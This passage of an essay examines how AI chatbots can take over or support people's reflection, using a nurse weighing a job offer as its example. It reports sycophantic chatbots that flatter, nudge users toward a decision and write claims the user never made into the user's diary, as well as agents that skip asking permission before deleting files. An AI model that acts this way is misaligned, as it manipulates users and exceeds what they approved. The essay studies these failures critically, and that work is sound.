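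In a milder proposal, people would tell the system their values, and it would recommend whatever fitted those values. Lara and Deckers thought this still left people too passive, because they could follow the advice without understanding how it related to their values. They might then be no better at making decisions if the machine stopped working. They would also have little reason to question the values they had started with. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change and that people don't always recognise what their values are. If the nurse had ranked security first in January, a system that kept applying that ranking could miss what she had learned about herself by June.

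In Lara and Deckers's own design, the person gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the AI looks for weaknesses in the person's reasoning. If the nurse says it would be selfish to leave, the AI might ask what she means by "selfish", or whether she would say the same of a colleague who left. It could check her claim that the ward can't find a replacement. It would also tell her where her view departs from common sense or from the main positions in ethics, and warn her if she is trying to decide after a bad night's sleep. Once she has chosen, it would help her carry out her decision, whatever it is.

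This is a good reply to the claim that taking ideas from an AI bypasses a person's own assessment, because the AI's job here is to prompt that assessment. The reply would also hold if machines were good at ethics. Lara and Deckers doubted that a computer could make real moral judgements, but they argued that people should keep deciding for themselves even if machines reasoned better, because practising moral judgement is part of living well.

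They described a design but did not test it, and neutrality would be hard to achieve. They wanted the assistant to have no built-in ethical perspective, but *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that checking whether a judgement is ethically plausible brings in some moral content. The assistant also has to choose what to challenge, so it could still steer the nurse even if she gives her view first and makes the final decision.

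Ordinary chatbots don't consistently let the person answer first. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* examined how three leading models replied to simulated messages about feelings. About two thirds of the replies interpreted why the feeling arose, and about a third invited the person to reflect on it. Claude invited reflection in roughly two thirds of its replies, and Gemini in fewer than one in ten.

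## What should an assistant do to keep the person doing the reflecting?

Researchers and designers have proposed many ways to stop an assistant from taking over someone's reflection. The table lists eight, with examples for the nurse who is thinking of leaving her ward. Researchers do not appear to have tested any of them by measuring how well people later reflect without the AI, so the randomised evidence comes from other tasks.

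| Behaviour | With the nurse | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the person's view first | "What's your own guess about why you want to go?" | Randomised, on tasks with right answers |
| Offer several readings, open to correction | "It could be the nights or the people. Or is it neither?" | Randomised for judgement, small design studies for reflection |
| Challenge without steering | "You dread every shift, but you stayed late on Tuesday. How do those fit?" | Randomised, on how people weigh evidence |
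| Let the person write the summary | "How would you sum up tonight?" | Randomised, on memory and learning |
| Ask for a decision once | Accepting "not yet" as an answer | Correlational |
| Keep praise out of requests to decide | "Do you want to reply this week?" | Argued |
| Reduce help over time | Five questions in the first week, one in the fourth | Randomised, in teaching |
| Suggest time away or another person | "Who has seen you at work on a day shift?" | Argued |

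### Asking before answering

If the chatbot asks for the nurse's view first, she has to search her memory before she sees a fluent explanation, and she can then compare that explanation with her own view. Researchers have tested this idea as "cognitive forcing", which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap an ingredient to cut the carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. An AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some people had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to reveal it. These designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when the AI simply gave its suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was also greatest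 for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

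If the nurse types "I'm finished with nursing" at midnight, she may feel she has to defend it the next day. The assistant might reduce that risk by asking for a rough guess instead of an answer. Delay is also a drawback when someone mainly needs information, as in the tutoring experiment, where students who had to read alone first did worse on the exam.

### Readings and objections

A single explanation can become convincing just because someone has spent time on it. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained why one outcome might happen came to think it more likely, and that explaining an alternative outcome as well reduced this effect. An assistant that offers the nurse two explanations might also reduce it, although the people in those experiments came up with the explanations themselves.

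Cheng and colleagues argue in their study of oracle use that an AI can preserve uncertainty by offering several interpretations for the user to judge. For personal reflection, the evidence comes from small studies of tools such as JobMate, whose users corrected some of the chatbot's inferences about them. The chatbot still selects the interpretations, so it should say that all of them may be wrong. A short list would probably help more than a long one, since options tend to start looking alike to people who rate every feature of each.

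Challenging someone fairly is harder, because an objection usually favours one side. A 1984 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues suggests a way to avoid this. They asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate studies of whether it deters crime. Telling people to be fair did little to reduce their bias. Their bias fell more when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

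A chatbot could ask the nurse the same question. If she treats one bad week as proof that she should leave, it might ask whether she would have taken a good week as a reason to stay. This helps her check how she is using the evidence without telling her what to conclude. Pointing out that two of her remarks conflict can also help her do this.

Frequent challenges may have a downside, though. In the three-week study described earlier, people who used an AI that always contradicted them asked it for verdicts slightly more often than people who used a balanced one.

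### Summaries, decisions and praise

If the nurse, rather than the chatbot, writes the summary at the end of a conversation, she has to decide what mattered, and research on the generation effect suggests that she will remember it better. The career trial can't show how much this helps, because its two runs differed in more than who wrote the summaries. The chatbot wrote them in the student run and participants wrote their own in the larger run, but the participants and the rest of the instructions also changed.

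A tired person who writes her own summary of the conversation may leave out the most useful thing she said. A reasonable compromise is for her to write first and for the chatbot to then quote one thing she left out.

Nepal and colleagues propose three rules for reflection chatbots after auditing that trial:

- Ask for each decision once, and treat "I'm not sure", "later" or a mixture of the options as an answer.
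- Never praise an option in the same reply that asks the person to choose.
- Leave it to a written summary at the end to pull the person's choices together into a plan.

The audit gives some support to the rule about asking once. When people answered the chatbot's requests with a decision, they sounded about as certain as when they volunteered one (4.31 against 4.35 on the five-point scale). The weakly worded commitments came after the chatbot had asked again. People who received more requests also ended up with more career doubt, but hesitant people may have prompted more requests.

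Accepting "not yet" could also help someone avoid a decision for months. If the clinic wants an answer by Friday, the chatbot should say so, since the deadline is a fact about her situation. It can do that without asking her again to choose.

The rule about praise rests only on an argument by Nepal and colleagues that praising an option while asking about it turns the question into a nudge. Nobody has tested that combination separately, and the overall amount of praise had no clear link to how people fared. The rule has very little downside, because the chatbot can still be warm in its other replies.

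### Stepping back

The evidence that help should shrink as people improve is stronger in teaching than in app design. In experiments from 2002, Alexander Renkl and colleagues gave learners worked solutions with more and more steps missing, until the learners were solving whole problems themselves. These learners did better on similar new problems than learners who alternated between complete solutions and whole problems.

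A journaling chatbot could withdraw its help gradually, as a teacher does, by asking five questions an evening in the first week and one in the fourth, then inviting the user to write their own. But a teacher can tell from a pupil's answers when the pupil is ready for less help, and a chatbot has no similar way to judge this. Some users' lives would also get harder just as the questions decreased, so they should be able to increase the number again.

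Ul Alam recommends alternating between work with AI and work without it, and suggests that people who rely on it heavily for reasoning write their first drafts without it. Someone keeping a diary could write for ten minutes before opening the chatbot. He also built a free self-check, PAUSE, that asks people how they have used AI over the previous two weeks, but he presents no evidence that it is a reliable measure.

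A chatbot can sometimes help most by ending the conversation. Cheng and colleagues point out that a language model will discuss an unanswerable question, such as whether a past decision was right, for as long as the user likes, and they suggest that this may encourage rumination. A day's break would also let short-lived influences fade, such as the shift in values that had nearly vanished by the end of the next dilemma.

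A colleague can tell the nurse things she has never typed into a chatbot, such as how she looks at the end of a day shift. But nobody has shown that a chatbot's suggestion to talk to someone leads to better reflection, and a person who turned to the chatbot because they had nobody else may take the suggestion as a dismissal. The chatbot could first ask the nurse whether there is anyone she would want to talk to, and continue the conversation if there isn't.

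### Instructions that someone can check

A designer still has to get a model to behave in these ways. Nepal and colleagues divide the career chatbot's instructions into rules that anyone can check by reading the output, such as a length limit, and rules about manner, such as being gently challenging. In the larger run, 72% of replies kept to the two-sentence limit and 98% of sessions ended with the scripted closing. The rules about manner had much less effect, and the chatbot praised people often and rarely challenged them.

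They therefore suggest rewriting rules about manner so that people can count whether the chatbot follows them.

| Original instruction | Suggested version |
|---|---|
| Don't be overly agreeable | At most one affirming clause per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision |
| Ask gently challenging questions | A second model writes one counterpoint per session, and the system records whether the chatbot delivered it |
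| Keep replies to one or two sentences | No change, since anyone can count sentences |

Nobody notices when a chatbot breaks a rule about manner, such as an instruction to challenge the user, because its replies still look pleasant. The people who write such instructions are often experts in counselling or education, and they write them as they would brief a human colleague. Counting how often the chatbot challenges users would reveal the problem, and software could check each reply before the user sees it. Nepal and colleagues expect the problem to outlast GPT-4o, because developers train and test models on instructions that software can score.

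However, the chatbot didn't always follow its rules, even when they were checkable. The student version was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 39% of its turns asked for several answers. It was also instructed to collect at least 15 responses per session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. In the larger run, replies fitted the length limit 82% of the time early in a session and 62% after the fifteenth turn. Nepal and colleagues say that someone will notice when rewritten rules fail, but they don't promise that those rules will work better.

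A chatbot can also follow a rule and still do harm. The career chatbot asked for decisions because its script required it. Counting a chatbot's counterpoints and questions may not show whether they are useful, since the count would include trivial objections, such as "Have you thought about the parking?", and leading questions. Developers would still need people to read some of the conversations, preferably with the users' consent.

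### The Reflective Agency Framework

Kim and colleagues base their Reflective Agency Framework on philosophy rather than transcripts. It draws on Aristotle's idea that a voluntary action originates in the person who acts, and on Martin Heidegger's warning that technology can lead people to treat everything as a resource to measure and manage. They derived five principles and, in 2025, compared six journaling and wellbeing apps against them.

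| Principle | What it asks for | What the apps did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal origination | The user starts the reflection and supplies its meaning | Day One offered templates and left the writing to the user |
| Calibrated responsiveness | The AI gives more or less help depending on the user's state | Replika adapted to the user's mood, while Wysa kept to a more fixed structure |
| Reflective ambiguity | Several meanings stay open | Mindsera summed up states of mind in figures such as "25% stress and 75% frustration" |
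| Transparency of mediation | The user can see how the AI reached an interpretation | Rosebud gave suggestions without showing where they came from |
| Self-continuity and ethical flourishing | The tool connects entries over time and supports the user's values | Mindsera tracked recurring topics, while Wysa kept each session separate |

The sixth app, Youper, offered reflections only when the user prompted it. Kim and colleagues also criticise Wysa for responding to a user's report of ongoing stress with a gratitude list, which may stop the user from looking for the cause. The apps may have changed since then.

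The framework is most useful for showing that these aims can conflict. To give the nurse more help when she is low, an app has to infer that she is low, which is an interpretation she didn't initiate. It may also need to collect a lot of information about her. Kim and colleagues suggest that apps propose such adjustments and let users accept, postpone or reject them.

They also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to start their reflections by themselves always or most of the time, and 13 disagreed that an entry would still reflect their own thoughts if an AI rephrased it. When asked what an AI should do after misreading an entry, 11 wanted an easy way to correct it and none wanted follow-up questions. This suggests that asking another question is not always the respectful response.

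The survey is too small to show what most users want, and it doesn't test whether the principles improve anyone's reflection. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users' preferences may not match what helps them in the long run.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published documents about how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model and states that it plays "a crucial role" in training. The January 2026 version asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It accepts reliance that a person would approve of if they thought about it. For example, someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming.

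By that standard, the nurse could reasonably let Claude compare two pension schemes. It is less clear whether she would approve of asking it every evening what she feels, and Claude would usually have to guess. Several people who saw charts of their own oracle use did not approve of it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Under one of the Spec's principles, "Seek the truth together", models should help people make their own best decisions. But users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines, so a company could still build a journaling app that tells people what they feel, within OpenAI's limits.

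According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter for personal questions. If someone asks why they always fall for unavailable people, a good assistant would first ask whether that is true.

The September draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which will guide the company's models from 2027, is mainly about keeping people in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). But being able to stop an AI doesn't ensure that people think for themselves, because a chatbot that obeys every command to stop could still persuade the nurse that she has outgrown her job.

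These documents consist largely of rules about manner, the kind that GPT-4o did not follow in the career trial. That result may not apply here, because companies can train models on such rules as well as put them in a system prompt. OpenAI has also begun to measure whether its models behave as it intends. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well they follow the Model Spec.

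### Do models support people's agency?

Outside researchers have built tests too. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used *HumanAgencyBench* to test 25 models on six behaviours they expect to support human agency, meaning people's capacity to shape their own future deliberately. For each behaviour, they had a language model write 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model scored the replies, starting each at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

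| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, before money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
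| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to be a partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

The test of important decisions is closest to the nurse's situation. Models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended what to do. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on this test and xAI's averaged 17.8%. But Anthropic's models did worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1%, so a model can decline to decide for someone and still push them towards conventional priorities.

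All 25 models are now out of date, and the newer ones did not consistently score higher. Some of the newest scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, which many older models almost never did. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

The scores also depend on contested judgements about what agency requires. In a check with 468 people, individual raters agreed rather poorly with one another, and the scoring model matched their average rating more closely than individual raters did. Each test is a single message and reply, so it can't show whether an assistant would ask again after someone hesitates. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a ranking or a target.

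Newer results are no more reassuring. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared people's and models' choices in scenarios where one option favoured autonomy. People chose that option 54% of the time at low stakes and 46% at high stakes. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 never chose it in about 80 trials each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 sometimes did, and Grok 4 chose it about as often at high stakes as at low. Newer models have replaced these too.

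A model's multiple-choice answers may poorly predict what it does in conversation. When Sturgeon and colleagues first tried a multiple-choice format, the models' choices were inconsistent with their written replies. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents ask permission before doing things such as deleting files, found a similar gap. Every model chose asking less often when using tools than when only judging whether someone should ask.

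A good score on that test can mislead. A simple keyword rule agreed with human judgements more often than eight of the ten models did. But when the researchers changed one important feature of a scenario, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule's answer changed in only 9 of 48 cases. An assistant that asked the nurse a question in every reply might likewise score well on a test of reflection without responding to anything she had said.

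### When a question is the wrong kind of help

An assistant that never answers can be paternalistic. The nurse is an adult, and if she asks what the chatbot thinks, it would be odd for it to decide that she needs more practice at thinking. She may also have reflected for months already. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is vague and still prefer the best available answer to a delay.

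This is a good objection to withholding answers, but not to delaying them. The chatbot can ask for her view once and then, if she still wants an opinion, give one and explain its reasons and what information it lacks. She could also tell the chatbot in January not to give her verdicts about her job. If it reminds her of this in June, it is following her own decision, as long as she can still change her mind.

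People in distress may need more direct help. In Kim and colleagues' survey, people wanted more structured support when they felt sad or anxious than when joyful or inspired. A question such as "What do you think that feeling means?" could prolong rumination in someone who has been asking themselves the same thing all night. If someone may be in danger, the chatbot should stop the exercise and help them reach a person who can keep them safe. Both versions of the career chatbot had a fixed response for anyone who mentioned self-harm.

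Users may also choose the assistant that does more of the thinking. Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that protected them best, and people in the sycophancy experiments preferred the AI that agreed with them. A company that makes its chatbot more demanding could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. But among the people who donated their chat histories, far more leaned towards wanting help to reach their own conclusions than towards wanting direction. Companies could offer both versions, though people who choose the demanding one when calm may switch it off when stressed.

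A plain form might work as well as a chatbot, and this is the hardest objection to answer. With a form, the person is asked for a decision once, gets no praise and writes their own summary. In the career trial, the form did slightly better than the conversation. If all eight behaviours mostly make a chatbot work like a form, it may be better to use the form.

The only reason to use a chatbot instead of a form is that it can do things a form can't, such as noticing that Tuesday's journal entry contradicts Friday's or explaining a pension rule. Otherwise, it could give the person three questions and not respond until they have finished writing. Researchers could compare this approach with a form and an ordinary chatbot, then test how well participants reflect without help a month later.

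### The nurse's conversation, handled badly and then well

The nurse comes home from a night shift and writes that the clinic has offered her the job. She can't tell whether she wants it or only needs a rest, and she has to reply by Friday.

In the bad version, the chatbot tells her, "It takes courage to put yourself first. It sounds like you've outgrown the ward. Are you ready to say yes?" The chatbot praises leaving as brave before she has decided whether to leave. It then offers its own interpretation, that she has "outgrown" the ward, and asks about the job before she has time to consider whether she agrees.

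She writes that she doesn't know, because she would miss her patients. The chatbot replies that this shows how caring she is, then asks, "But if you had to pick today, which would it be?" She writes, "The clinic, I suppose." Her first answer was honest, but the chatbot treats it as a failure to answer. It also responds to her one reason for staying with a compliment and doesn't explore it.

The chatbot then writes a summary for her diary: "I've given the ward everything, and I'm ready for a job that values me." She never mentioned feeling undervalued, but the claim is now in her diary, written in the first person.

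In the good version, the chatbot answers the same opening message by asking, "What's your own guess at the moment, even if it's rough?" She writes that she is probably just finished with nursing. The chatbot can now work with her own view, and because it asked only for a guess, she can drop that view without embarrassment.

The assistant writes, "On Tuesday you said you'd stayed an hour late because you were enjoying yourself. How does that fit?" Both remarks are hers, and the assistant doesn't tell her which one to believe. She remembers that Tuesday was a day shift and that the colleague she finds most difficult was away.

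The chatbot suggests that the problem could be the nights, the colleague, or something she hasn't mentioned. She thinks it is mostly the nights. Then she asks the chatbot outright whether she should take the job.

The assistant answers her: "If the nights are the main problem, the clinic would solve that, but so might a day rota on your ward. I'd find out whether you can have one before Friday. I only know what you've told me this week, though." This gives her the advice she asked for and a reason she can check with her manager.

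She writes that she can't decide tonight. The chatbot accepts this and asks her to write down what she has worked out and what she still needs to know. She types, "I dread the nights. I don't know if I'd still want to leave without them. Ask about days." Her summary is plainer than the one in the bad version. The chatbot brought up the nights and the day rota, but she chose which of its ideas to keep and put them in her own words.

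The chatbot asks the nurse whether anyone has worked both days and nights with her. She names a friend from the ward, and the chatbot suggests that she talk to this friend before they continue. It has still steered the nurse a little by bringing up Tuesday, when it could have brought up a day shift she hated, which her friend may remember.
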